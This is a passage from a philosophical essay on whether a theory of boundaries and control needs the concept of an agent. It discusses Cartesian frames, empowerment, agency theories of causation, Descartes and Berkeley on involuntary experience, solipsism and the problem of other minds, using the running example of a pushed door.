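However, this neutrality depends on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose we replace the "push" column with two columns, "the wind pushes" and "the neighbour pushes". If the worlds don't record who or what pushed, the two columns are identical, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat a frame with duplicate columns as equivalent to one without them. If the worlds do record it, the columns differ, and "the neighbour pushed" becomes a separate event. The person still can't control that event, but describing it requires distinguishing the neighbour from the wind.

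Garrabrant also defines observation in terms of options. One can observe an event if, for any two options *a* and *b*, one also has the option "*a* if the event happens, and *b* if it doesn't". The person in the matrix can't observe the push, because they have no option to lock the door if something pushes and unlock it otherwise. A peephole would give them that option and its opposite, adding two rows to the matrix. They could then observe the push but still not control it. They would also gain control of a new event, "the door is locked exactly when something pushes".

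In a frame with at least one environment, nobody can both observe and control the same event. Observing an event here means being able to make one's choice depend on it, and the frame treats the whole episode as a single choice. If a person who controls whether a door ends up locked could also observe it, they would have the option "unlock it if it ends up locked, and lock it if it ends up unlocked", which is contradictory. The person can still see a door that they have just locked, but this does not count as observing in the frame's sense, because their choice cannot depend on how the door ends up.

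### The same door from outside

Every frame has a dual, which swaps the two sides:

$$(A, E, \cdot)^* = (E, A, \star), \quad \text{where } e \star a = a \cdot e.$$

For the door, this means transposing the matrix:

| | lock | unlock |
|---|---|---|
| **push** | *w*₁: locked, pushed, shut | *w*₃: unlocked, pushed, open |
| **no push** | *w*₂: locked, not pushed, shut | *w*₄: unlocked, not pushed, shut |

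The worlds are the same, but now the outside controls the push and can neither ensure nor prevent the door being locked. The outside can keep the door shut by not pushing, but it can't force the door open, because the door may be locked. So the two sides have the same power over whether the door opens, since either can prevent it but neither can ensure it alone. Without the peephole, neither side has any power over whether the door is locked if and only if something pushes.

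Transposing the matrix again gives the original frame, so neither side is mathematically privileged. This supports the idea of "no privileged perspective", if that means giving the agent no special place in the model. But a statement about control is true or false only relative to a side. For example, "the push is controllable" is true from outside the door and false from inside.

The dual frame also treats the wind as having options. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the row side as an agent that can freely choose, which is a strange way to describe wind. The definitions of ensuring and preventing use only rows and columns, but the idea of control may still imply a controller.

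Supervisory control theory has no such symmetry, because the machine produces events and the supervisor disables them. Ramadge and Wonham separate the machine sharply from the supervisor to make the problem easier to define, but they admit that this may seem artificial in some computer systems.

### Degrees of control

Garrabrant's definition of control is strict. Suppose we add a column for the building having burned down last night, which leads to the same world whether the person meant to lock the door or unlock it. The person can't prevent any event that includes this world or ensure any event that leaves it out, so they control nothing. Frames don't include probabilities, so this is true even if the chance of a fire was one in a million.

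Empowerment is a measure of control that allows for degrees. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, state the original definition as

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_1, \ldots, a_n)} I(A_1, \ldots, A_n;\, O_n).$$

Here *A*₁ to *Aₙ* are a series of actions, *Oₙ* is the observation that follows them, and *I* is the information, in bits, that the actions carry about the observation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures how much influence someone could have, whatever they actually do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero if actions make no difference, and log₂ *N* bits if someone can choose freely among *N* distinguishable outcomes.

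Suppose the person inside can either say "wait" or stay silent, and then notices whether the pushing stops. If the neighbour stops nine times out of ten when asked, and carries on nine times out of ten when not asked, the person's empowerment is

$$1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits},$$

where *H* is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question, as before. If the wind drops half the time whatever the person says, their empowerment over it is zero. A bolt that always works gives them one bit of empowerment over whether the door is locked.

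Abel and colleagues describe a mouse that walks along a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light changes. In the room at the other end, the mouse has full control of the light. The mouse's control increases gradually across the rooms in between, so no single room marks the point where control begins.

Empowerment has a symmetry much like that of frames. In Abel and colleagues' model, an agent and an environment are the same kind of mathematical object, since each takes the history so far and returns probabilities for the next signal. Swapping the labels of the signals turns one into the other. Abel and colleagues call how much a system's observations influence its actions its "plasticity", and prove that each side's empowerment equals the other side's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's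 actions are Bob's observations, so her empowerment equals his plasticity.

They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both controllable and uncontrollable events. But by their theorem, anything that interacts with such an agent would also count as an agent. If someone keeps adjusting a randomly flickering lamp that responds to its switch, both the person and the lamp would count as agents.

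An agent can misjudge its own empowerment. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the environment really works, from subjective empowerment, which depends on how the agent believes it works. Someone who doesn't know that their bolt has rusted through has one bit of subjective empowerment over the lock and no objective empowerment. This is a problem for step 1 of the agent-free argument, which assumes that interfaces show us what we can control. We only have beliefs about what we can control, and they can be wrong in the same way as a belief that there is a neighbour outside.

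Empowerment also measures influence whether or not the influence is useful. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that someone's empowerment can be large even if they can't achieve any of their goals. Suppose the person swapped the bolt for a panel of eight switches, each of which turns a small lamp on or off. They would have eight bits of empowerment instead of one, but they could no longer lock the door.

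Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of how likely a person would be to achieve each goal they might have, if they tried. The bolt would score higher on that measure for someone who might want the door locked, but the measure requires a list of possible goals. With a theory that leaves out agents, we can therefore measure how much difference one side makes to the other, but it is hard to measure whether that side can get what it wants.

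### Influence without control

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, have another way to separate what an agent can affect from what it can't. Some methods divide the state of the world into a controllable part *x* and an exogenous part *z*, which changes independently of anything the learner does:

$$p(z' \mid x, z, a) = p(z' \mid z).$$

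Here *a* is the learner's action and *z*′ is the exogenous part at the next moment. For the person at the door, the weather is exogenous. They can't change it, but it may still affect their decisions, since they might bolt the door if they expect a gale. In the mouse's rooms, the coin toss is exogenous, but the light is exogenous only in the room where the lever does nothing.

If a neighbour usually stops pushing when asked, the pushing isn't exogenous, because asking makes a difference. But it isn't controllable in Garrabrant's sense either. Suppose the person can either ask or stay silent. The columns of the matrix are then the ways the neighbour might respond: always pushing, never pushing, pushing unless asked, and pushing only if asked. Whatever the person does, the neighbour pushes in some columns and not in others, so the person can neither ensure the push nor prevent it. In this matrix,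 the neighbour's pushing is as uncontrollable as the wind, even though a polite request works nine times out of ten.

The table below compares the neighbour with the bolt, the wind, and a voice-controlled motor that pushes the door from outside. The motor responds to "wait" exactly as often as the neighbour does.

| | Can the person ensure and prevent it? | Is it exogenous? | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
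| The bolt being locked | both | no | 1 bit |
| The wind pushing | neither | yes | 0 bits |
| The neighbour pushing | neither | no | about 0.53 bits |
| The motor pushing | neither | no | about 0.53 bits |

The neighbour differs from both the bolt and the wind, so a theory of boundaries and control needs at least a category for things that one can influence but not control. The motor belongs in that category too, so not everything in it is an agent. The category also excludes some agents. If the neighbour is wearing headphones and can't hear the person, the neighbour's pushing is exogenous, just like the wind's.

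The figures in the table also assume that the neighbour responds with fixed probabilities, but a real neighbour might behave differently after working out what the person is trying to do. The neighbour's actions in turn affect what the person can do.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, study this mutual influence in simulations where each agent tries to maximise its own empowerment. Each agent wants to control its own future state and treats the actions of the others as interference. In the simplest, one-dimensional case, their formula for empowerment becomes

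$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N + J}\right) \text{ bits},$$

where *S* is the strength of the agent's own effect on its future state, *N* is background noise and *J* is the interference from other agents. If *S* is 3 and *N* is 1, an agent on its own has one bit of empowerment. If another agent adds interference of 2, the first agent's empowerment falls to half a bit. An increase of 2 in the background noise would have reduced it by exactly the same amount.

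In one simulation, a tendon connects two pendulums, each with its own agent. If one agent is stronger, it comes to dominate the other, but if they are about equally strong, they cooperate. In another simulation, 125 agents form a flock. Flocks in this kind of model usually settle on a common direction, but these agents split into two groups that move in opposite directions. In both simulations, no agent is trying to influence any other.

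These results seem to show that much can be done by treating other agents as noise, but Shah and colleagues still treat them as agents when calculating *J*, which depends on what the others do. They assume that each agent responds in the best way to all the rest, which nobody would assume about a source of noise such as the wind.

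## What control shows about oneself and the world outside

The push at the door is uncontrollable only from the inside, which suggests an objection to the agent-free argument. A theory of "membranes and things I can't control" no longer assumes that the neighbour is an agent, but it still seems to contain one agent, whoever "I" refers to. If so, it gives one's own side the special place that its supporters didn't want any side to have.

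The objection would fail if "can" had a definition that didn't mention agents. Philosophers have looked for one in a long dispute over what causes are.

### Causes as things an agent could use

In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that an event *A* causes a different event *B* if and only if bringing about *A* would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about *B*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. A fall in air pressure lowers the needle and brings storms, so low readings and storms occur together although neither causes the other.

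Suppose that the pressure is low on 30 days out of 100, that the needle always shows this, and that storms come on 20 of those days and on no others. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 20/30. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand, without checking the weather, should expect one with the same probability as on any other day:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) \approx 0.67, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = 0.2.$$

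In Pearl's notation, *do* means that something set the reading from outside the usual chain of causes. Menzies and Price would say that the reading doesn't cause the storm, because nobody could use it to bring one about.

Critics objected that the definition is circular, since to bring something about is to cause it. Menzies and Price answered by comparing causation with colour. People can learn what "looks red" means from examples, without a definition. Similarly, everyone has experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Price later explained in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014) that "experience" here means having done something rather than having watched it, as in a job advertisement that asks for teaching experience.

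Another difficulty was that many causes are beyond anyone's control. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price replied that the earthquake resembles situations people can control, such as seismologists' simulations of moving plates. But small models sometimes leave out processes that matter at full size. A model resembles an earthquake in the relevant way only if the same causes are at work in both, so the reply relies on the idea of causation, which it was supposed to explain.

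Freedom is also the wrong requirement. An experimenter might look up the air pressure and freely choose to set the barometer's needle to match it. Storms would still follow low readings, although the readings would not cause them.

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock avoid these problems by defining an intervention without mentioning agents. Suppose that we want to know whether *X* (the reading) causes *Y* (the storm), and that some event *I* changes *X*. The event is an intervention if it meets four conditions:

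- *I* alone fixes *X*, so that *X* no longer responds to its usual causes.
- *I* does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*.
- Nothing that affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X* also causes *I*.
- *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were.

The experimenter who looked up the pressure breaks the third condition. A loose spring that jams the needle could meet all four, as long as the air pressure didn't loosen it. Scientists often call events of this kind natural experiments.

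The same approach works for the door. "I can stop the door" means that the door would stop if an intervention put enough weight against its inside. That weight could be a person or a heavy sack that fell off a shelf. The rows of Garrabrant's matrix can then be settings of the things inside the door, so "control" refers to one side of the door but doesn't require anyone to be there.

All four conditions use causal words, so the account has to assume causation and can't explain it to someone who has no idea of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this circle is harmless, because one can check the conditions without already knowing whether *X* causes *Y*. But checking them does require knowing about other causes. *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity* (Gijsbers and de Bruin, 2014) points out that this makes it mysterious how anyone acquires causal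 knowledge in the first place, and solves the problem by deriving the idea of an intervention from a more primitive idea of agency.

If they are right, people learn about agency before they learn about causes in general. A theory need not introduce its terms in the order people learn them, so its defender can accept this and still leave agents out of the foundation. This order of learning is more awkward for someone who wants the foundation to contain only what we know, because that person must explain how we know about causes without relying on our knowledge that we act.

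### Whose options

Price thinks that an account of causation based on interventions still involves agents. Woodward had written that our notion of causation developed because in some situations we could manipulate one thing by manipulating another. Price replied that the "we" in this sentence can't be eliminated, because what counts as manipulable depends on who is asking.

On Price's account, anyone making a decision divides the world into options and fixtures. Options are the things they take themselves to be deciding, directly or indirectly, and fixtures are everything else. For the person at the door, leaning on it is a direct option, keeping it shut is an indirect one, and the weather is a fixture.

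People with different interests may draw the line between fixtures and options in different places. Woodward discusses a patient who dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have prevented the death by bringing some, but we don't blame the stranger, because we don't treat such a visit as a serious possibility. Woodward accepts that this makes causal judgements slightly subjective. Price would say that we have put the stranger's behaviour among the fixtures, and that someone else could put it among the options.

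Price compares causation with being a foreigner. Foreigners are real, but people on each side of a border apply the word to those on the other side, and neither group is wrong. Creatures that had no tribes or nations couldn't use the word. Price thinks that creatures that never acted would similarly have no use for the idea of a cause, and that agents who experienced time in the opposite direction from us would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects. However, *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that agency can't fully account for how we use causal language.

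Even if Price is right, it follows only that nobody but an agent could use a theory of boundaries and control. The theory needn't mention agents, just as a colour chart needn't mention eyes, though only someone who can see can use it. Price makes a similar point about our ancestors, who had to be agents to acquire the idea of a cause but didn't have to think of themselves as agents. The theory does need a list of the things that can vary on each side. In a frame, this list is the set of rows or columns, and both the wind and the neighbour have one.

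Control also requires two sides. Pearl writes that if a model includes the whole universe, interventions disappear, because "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction". Some philosophers disagree, since a physicist can imagine the universe in a different state now and calculate what would happen next. However, that calculation doesn't specify anything that could have produced the different state, as a claim about control must. A theory of control therefore needs vantage points, but it can leave open whether there is an agent at any of them.

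### Knowing what one is doing

The person inside the door might say there is certainly an agent on their side, because they know they are holding the door. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. In her example, a man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when the list and the detective's record both say "butter", the detective's mistake is in the record, but the man's is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list.

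Like the detective, the neighbour listening from the hallway has to work out what the person inside is doing, which the person inside normally doesn't have to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes a similar remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein about his own words and actions: "I do not relate to them as an observer".

This gives people a limited advantage in knowing about their own agency. The person at the door may know without observation that they are trying to bolt it, but they need observation to know that the bolt works. If it has rusted through, they have a goal but aren't steering anything towards it, and they will find this out the same way the neighbour does, by seeing the door open.

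A person who has decided to hold the door knows what they are doing because they have decided to do it. This knowledge is not a prediction they could have made before deciding. Price argues that people can't believe they already know what they will do while also believing they are still deciding it. Emmy ran into trouble when choosing between the five and the ten because she was already certain what she would do. The same trouble need not arise for the person at the door, whose knowledge comes from the decision.

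The agent-free argument concerns other things, so its conclusion doesn't conflict with knowledge of one's own agency. But the proposal behind it was to describe "you" by a membrane too, and that seems to leave out something you know. The best defence is that the foundation should be equally usable from both sides of the door. The neighbour, if there is one, has the same advantage in the hallway, and a theory that relied on either person's special knowledge would no longer treat the two sides alike. (Johann Gottlieb Fichte would have rejected the idea that this knowledge comes first, since he held that nobody becomes aware of themselves as a free agent until another one calls on them.)

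### The argument from involuntary experience

If people know at least something about what they do, perhaps they can learn about the outside world from what they don't do. Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), used this idea to argue that material things exist. Newman (1994), in *Descartes on Unknown Faculties and Our Knowledge of the External World*, reconstructs the argument as a process of elimination. With the premises about God filled in, it runs as follows:

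1. Some of my ideas, such as the heat I feel beside a fire, come to me without my cooperation and often against my will.
2. Something produces these ideas, and it is either in me or outside me.
3. I am a purely thinking thing, and nothing happens in my mind without my being aware of it.
4. I am not aware of producing these ideas.
5. So something outside me produces them.
6. It must be a body, God, or some other created thing, such as a spirit.
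7. I have a strong natural inclination to believe that bodies produce them, and no way of discovering my mistake if I am wrong.
8. God would be a deceiver if he had made me like this and the belief were false, but God is not a deceiver.
9. So bodies produce my ideas, and bodies exist.

Newman stresses that the argument has two separate conclusions, that my ideas have an outside cause and that this cause is a body. Neither implies the other. God could send me ideas of fires in a world without bodies, and bodies could exist in a world where my mind made up all its ideas.

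My lack of control supports only the first conclusion. It doesn't help show that the cause is a body, because I would have no more control over ideas that came from a spirit. Falkenstein, in *Descartes, Meditations VIb*, explains that Descartes rules out spirits by appealing to God's honesty. We feel inclined to believe in bodies, nothing in our experience suggests that spirits are responsible, and an honest God would not leave us with an error we couldn't detect.

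George Berkeley argues from the same experience that another mind exists. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he observes that he can call up images and change them at will. But when he opens his eyes in daylight, he can't choose whether to see or what he will see. He concludes in section 29, "There is therefore some other Will or Spirit that produces them."

In the preceding sections, Berkeley argues that ideas are inactive, so one idea can't produce another. Something must produce them, and since he has already argued that matter doesn't exist, it must be an active, immaterial thing, which he calls a spirit. If my own will isn't producing what I see, another spirit's must be. Berkeley adds that what we see is much steadier and more orderly than what we imagine, and takes this as a sign that the other spirit is wise and good. He identifies this spirit as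 God, and the laws of nature as the regular ways in which God gives us ideas.

Berkeley turns to other people in section 145, where he says that we can know other spirits only by their operations, or by the ideas they cause in us. He learns from certain movements and changes that "certain particular agents, like myself", are involved in producing them. Scholars disagree about whether this is an argument from analogy or an inference from effects to causes. Berkeley thinks we have less evidence for other people than for God, because God's effects are everywhere and other people's are comparatively few. A person's will can move only that person's own limbs, and God has to make the movement perceptible to others.

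Berkeley would therefore say that an agent is behind the push at the door either way. If the wind is blowing, God alone produces the push, and if the neighbour is there, God produces it on the occasion of the neighbour's movement. Someone deciding whether to say "come in" would still need to know whether it was the wind or the neighbour.

Descartes and Berkeley agree about which ideas they can't control but disagree about what causes them. To identify the cause, Descartes relies on God's honesty, and Berkeley on his earlier argument that matter doesn't exist. This supports the second step of the agent-free argument, at least where control is concerned, because my inability to control something is, on its own, consistent with either an agent or a mechanism causing it.

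### An unknown faculty

Both arguments must also show that the cause is outside me. Descartes raised the main objection himself in the Third Meditation. He considered arguing that the heat of the fire must come from something else because he felt it whether he wanted to or not. He then noticed that some of his own impulses oppose his will, and that "some other faculty not yet fully known to me" might produce his sensations without help from outside. Newman calls this the unknown faculty doubt.

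Dreams give us a reason to doubt that whatever we can't control comes from outside us. Someone may dream of a stranger forcing a door open and be unable to stop it. The push is as uncontrollable as one in waking life, but the dreamer's own mind is producing it. In the First Meditation, most scholars think, Descartes first raises doubt about whether there is an external world with the idea of a deceiver, but Newman argues that he was already using dreams to raise it.

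In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes answers the worry about a hidden faculty with the third premise of his argument. If I am a purely thinking thing, any hidden faculty of mine would be a faculty of thinking, and I would be aware of it whenever it was working. He couldn't say this in the Third Meditation because he hadn't yet proved that he was purely a thinking thing. Much now depends on this premise, and it seems false. A forgotten name may come to mind an hour after I have stopped trying to remember it, without my being aware of whatever retrieved it.

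Berkeley rules out hidden faculties in a different way. He holds that a spirit is simple and undivided, and that a mind can produce ideas only by willing them. To speak of producing ideas without willing them, he says, is only to play with words. It would follow that any idea I don't will must come from another spirit. But this makes the conclusion true by definition, and it would imply that another spirit produces the stranger in my dream. Berkeley could accept that, but he also uses dreams to show that things can appear far away while existing only in the mind, and this does little to show that their cause is outside it.

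Even if lack of control isn't proof of an outside cause, it might still be evidence. How strong it is depends on how much more we would expect it if there were an outside cause than if there weren't:

$$\frac{P(\text{outside} \mid \text{no control})}{P(\text{no outside} \mid \text{no control})} = \frac{P(\text{no control} \mid \text{outside})}{P(\text{no control} \mid \text{no outside})} \times \frac{P(\text{outside})}{P(\text{no outside})}$$

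Suppose I can never control experiences that come from outside, and can't control nine in ten of those my mind makes up by itself. The first fraction on the right is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If I first thought the two explanations equally likely, the probability of an outside cause would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.53. The order and steadiness that Berkeley mentions would raise it much more, since dreams are usually less orderly than waking life. When the two possible causes of a push are the wind and a neighbour, the corresponding fraction is exactly 1, because I certainly couldn't control the push in either case.

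The objection also shows that being outside someone's control is different from being outside their boundary. In Critch's division of a person, the heart is inside, but most people can't stop theirs at will. The person does control the bolt on the door, which is outside their skin. In a frame, anything that isn't one of the person's options belongs to the other side, which could include their heartbeat, their moods and whatever produces their dreams. A frame therefore always has an "outside", but only in the sense that some things aren't up to the person. To show that something exists beyond the skin or the door, one needs evidence about where the influence comes from.

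A defender of the agent-free argument can accept all this, but it weakens the claim that we know only "membranes and things we can't control", because knowing that I can't control something doesn't tell me there is a membrane between us.

### Three kinds of solipsism

The writer who welcomed the membrane proposal compared it to solipsism, which comes in three forms. Metaphysical solipsism is the view that my mind is the only one that exists. Epistemological solipsism is the view that mine is the only mind I can know to exist. Conceptual solipsism is the view that mine is the only mind I can think about.

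The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* treats the conceptual form of solipsism as the true one. The sole survivor of a nuclear war might correctly believe that no other minds exist, but wouldn't be a solipsist, because the survivor would still understand what it would be for someone else to be in pain. A true solipsist takes "pain" to mean "my pain" and can attach no meaning to the idea of someone else's pain.

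The agent-free argument conflicts with conceptual solipsism. The argument's second step is that a pattern could come from an agent or from something that isn't one, and nobody could consider these two possibilities without understanding what it would be for something other than themselves to be an agent.

It doesn't imply metaphysical solipsism either, because leaving a claim out is different from denying it. Let *T* be the basic theory and *A* the claim that there is an agent behind the door. The theory is meant to settle the matter neither way:

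$$T \nvdash A \quad \text{and} \quad T \nvdash \neg A,$$

where the crossed-out symbol means "does not prove". A metaphysical solipsist accepts ¬*A*, at least if the agent is supposed to have a mind. Euclid's geometry without the parallel postulate is similar. Someone who leaves the postulate out hasn't claimed that it is false, and can add either the postulate or its denial later.

Of the three, epistemological solipsism is the closest to the agent-free argument, which also appeals to what we can't know. But the agent-free argument needs only the weak claim that we are never certain whether something is an agent, and we can have excellent evidence without being certain. The *Other Minds* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "thin" doubts about what somebody is thinking or feeling from the "thick" doubt about whether everyone else is an automaton. The person at the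 door can wonder whether the neighbour or the wind is pushing without doubting that neighbours have minds.

If a defender goes further and says that nobody can know whether anything is an agent, this is sweeping scepticism but still not solipsism. Solipsism is about minds, and a thermostat can be an agent without having one. A solipsist also exempts their own mind from doubt, whereas this defender doesn't claim to know even that they themselves are an agent. A defender who did make that exception, and described the world as one known agent surrounded by things it can't control, would be much closer to solipsism.

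## Knowing that someone else is an agent

Almost everyone believes that there are other agents, but it is hard to say what justifies this belief. Philosophers have mostly worked on the problem of other minds instead. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on other minds reports that none of the several answers it describes has majority support. Most of these answers try to show that other people are conscious. It may be easier to show that something is an agent, because agency is a matter of what a system does, but this also establishes less, since even a thermostat is an agent in this sense.

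### Thin and thick doubt

The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Anita Avramides's distinction between thin and thick doubt. Everyone has thin doubts, which are about what someone else is thinking or feeling. The thick doubt is that everyone else might be an automaton that moves as people do but has no thoughts or feelings. Philosophers often call such automata zombies. This doubt comes from Descartes's idea that a demon might be deceiving him about everything.

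Answering the thick doubt may not help with thin ones. The person at the door could have a proof that neighbours aren't zombies and still not know whether this neighbour is annoyed. Some philosophers also think the person could know the neighbour is annoyed without answering the thick doubt.

The possibility of zombies gives us no reason to doubt that other people are agents. Suppose a zombie neighbour has lost its keys. It pushes at the door, and when the door doesn't open, it goes round to the back window. It is steering towards getting in, so it is an agent, although it has no experiences. To doubt that the neighbour is an agent, we need a different story, perhaps one in which a demon moves its limbs like a puppet's. But then the demon is steering, so there is still an agent, though it isn't the neighbour. If there were no agent at all, everything the neighbour seemed to do on purpose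 would have to be an accident.

Philosophers often trace the problem of other minds to an asymmetry. I usually know directly that I am in pain, but I know about your pain only from what you say and do. A. J. Ayer argued that even telepathy wouldn't remove this asymmetry, because any pain I felt through it would be mine. The asymmetry is smaller for agency. As with the rusted bolt, people may know directly what they are trying to do, but anyone can see whether they succeed.

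### Arguing from one's own case

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in 1865, and philosophers call it the argument from analogy. In simpler words, it runs:

1. Other people have bodies like mine, and I know in my own case that feelings depend on having such a body.
2. Other people also behave in ways that, in my own case, I know feelings cause.
3. So other people probably have feelings too.

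One objection is that nobody can check the conclusion. If I infer from smoke that there is a fire behind a hill, I can walk round the hill and look, but I have no similar way to check whether you are in pain. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied in 1972 that this doesn't weaken the argument, because a check could refute the conclusion as well as confirm it, and the two possibilities cancel out. Another reply is that the chance of getting more evidence later can't change how strong my present evidence is.

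The more common objection is that the argument generalises from a single case. Benham's *Analogies and Other Minds* quotes John Dupré's comparison with someone who comes across a radio and concludes that all hard rectangular objects make complicated noises. Ayer had tried to avoid this objection by pointing out that I have observed a connection between my own feelings and behaviour thousands of times. But all of these observations are of one person, so they are weak evidence that the connection holds in anyone else.

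Hyslop and Jackson accept that each of us has only one case to go on, our own, but argue that one case can be enough if it reveals a causal link. Hyslop later added that the link should run from states of the body to feelings, and not only from feelings to behaviour. Your wincing might have a purely physical cause, because the same behaviour can have different causes. But the same causes have the same effects, so if a certain state of my brain causes pain, the same state of your brain should too.

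Benham replies that an analogy depends on how similar two things are in relevant ways, not on the number of cases. Chemists can learn about gold in general from a single lump, because one lump of gold is much like another. This is a good answer to Dupré's radio example, since a radio has little in common with a brick. But the sceptic asks whether people are alike in having experiences, and we can't use the gold comparison to answer that without assuming that they are. Benham accepts that it is still hard to say which similarities are relevant.

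These objections matter much less if the conclusion is that the neighbour is an agent. We don't have to start from a single case, because we have watched dogs, chess opponents and thermostats steer towards things. We can also check the conclusion by blocking the neighbour's way and seeing whether they find another route, and nothing that would show steering is hidden in principle. We don't need Mill's premise about bodies either. This is an advantage, because a company can be an agent without a body like mine.

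### The best explanation

Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we believe in other minds for the same sort of reason that physicists believe in electrons. Nobody can see an electron, but electrons explain what we see better than anything else. Other people's behaviour also needs an explanation, and the best one is that they have minds. Pargetter considered three alternatives and found them all implausible: God might be controlling other people like puppets, I might be the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, or other people's mental states might be entirely different in kind from mine. This reasoning has an advantage over the argument from analogy because it also covers animals and people who behave very differently from me.

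The reasoning works well for the choice between the neighbour and the wind. Suppose, as before, that the neighbour stops pushing nine times out of ten when asked, and that the wind drops half the time whatever anyone says. The person asks on five separate occasions, and the pushing stops each time. If the five results are independent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{five stops} \mid \text{neighbour})}{P(\text{five stops} \mid \text{wind})} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^5 \approx 19.$$

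If the person began by thinking the two equally likely, they should now be about 95 per cent sure that it is the neighbour. The voice-controlled motor would have done just as well as the neighbour, so the ratio for those two is 1. The person can still tell them apart with another test, such as asking for two knocks. An engineer could build a motor that also knocked on request, but a motor that kept finding new ways to get the door open would itself be an agent.

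However, a knock is equally likely whether the neighbour is conscious or a zombie. By definition, a zombie behaves exactly as a conscious person would, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every test. Pargetter therefore has to rule out zombies as implausible, without any behavioural evidence against them. This difficulty doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether there is an agent outside, since both neighbours are agents.

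Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that the argument still relies on one's own case. The objection is strongest for felt qualities, such as the hurtfulness of pain. I could infer from your behaviour that burns put you in some inner state that makes you wince and cry out. But I know only from my own pains that such a state hurts. Melnyk concluded that a full answer may have to combine several approaches. Benham similarly suggests that arguments from analogy and from best explanation may depend on each other.

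Functionalists would reply that the inner state is all there is to pain. They define each mental state by its typical causes and effects, so careful observation of your behaviour would be enough to show that you are in pain. Hyslop argued that this reply is circular, because functionalism is a theory about all minds, including other people's, and nobody can know that it is true until they know that other people have minds. In practice, theorists test it against their own experience.

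Neither Melnyk's objection nor Hyslop's has much force against an inference to agency. Steering has no felt quality for the inference to leave out, and agents steer outcomes towards goals by definition, not as a matter of theory. Melnyk could still say that I learned what a goal is from having goals of my own. That may be where the concept came from, but I can apply it to a thermostat without supposing that the thermostat wants anything in the way I do.

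### Behaviour as a criterion

Mill and Pargetter think of the mind as hidden behind behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein, and later Norman Malcolm, thought that this picture creates the problem of other minds. Wittgenstein distinguished symptoms, which we find by experience to go with a thing, from criteria, which are part of the meaning of the word for it. On this view, going red in the face and shouting are criteria of anger. People learn the word "angry" from such behaviour, so they don't need to infer that the person shouting is angry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an angry table, which we can't make literal sense of. A cartoonist who wants to draw one has to give it something like a human expression of anger.

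A criterion is supposed to be neither a guarantee, since an actor can shout without being angry, nor ordinary evidence. Critics reply that if shouting doesn't logically imply anger, and experience hasn't shown that the two go together, it is hard to see how the meaning of a word could let us infer anger from shouting. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued in 1965 that Wittgenstein's followers had overlooked the possibility that children learn words such as "angry" as part of a whole system for explaining what people do. That system may deserve belief because it is simple and predicts well.

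Crispin Wright defends criteria by giving them a weaker role. If someone meets the criteria for being in pain, and I know of nothing that counts against it, I can reasonably say that they are in pain, though I may turn out to be wrong. Wright admits that this leaves room for scepticism, but only of a kind that applies to assertions in general.

The idea of a criterion fits agency better than it fits pain. Going round to the back window when the door is shut is part of what steering is, not a sign of some hidden process. Even so, one trip to the window doesn't prove that the neighbour is an agent, because steering also involves what the neighbour would have done if the window had been shut or the door open. A leaf blown from the door to the window might follow the same path. Concluding that the neighbour is an agent therefore requires inferring what would happen in other conditions from what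 has happened, as people do whenever they conclude that a bridge would hold a lorry.

But the usual criteria for having a mind would exclude some agents. Wittgenstein held that only a living human being, and what behaves like one, can have sensations or be conscious. Companies and thermostats don't behave like human beings in most respects, but they are still agents.

### Seeing what someone is doing

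People often say they can just see that a friend is upset. Max Scheler, writing in 1913, thought that philosophers should accept this, and that we are directly acquainted with other people's joy in their laughter and their shame in their blushing. John McDowell has defended a similar view since the 1970s, that we can perceive in someone's face or behaviour that they are in pain, without inferring it.

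People can pretend to be in pain, and a good actor looks just like someone who is. McDowell answers that what we see is either behaviour that expresses pain or behaviour that only seems to. We can't always tell which, but when it is genuine, we have seen more than an actor could show us, and so we know that the person is in pain. McDowell thinks perception can give us knowledge even though it sometimes fails. The earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts this kind of account because, even if genuine anger is visible, someone can see it without seeing that it is genuine.

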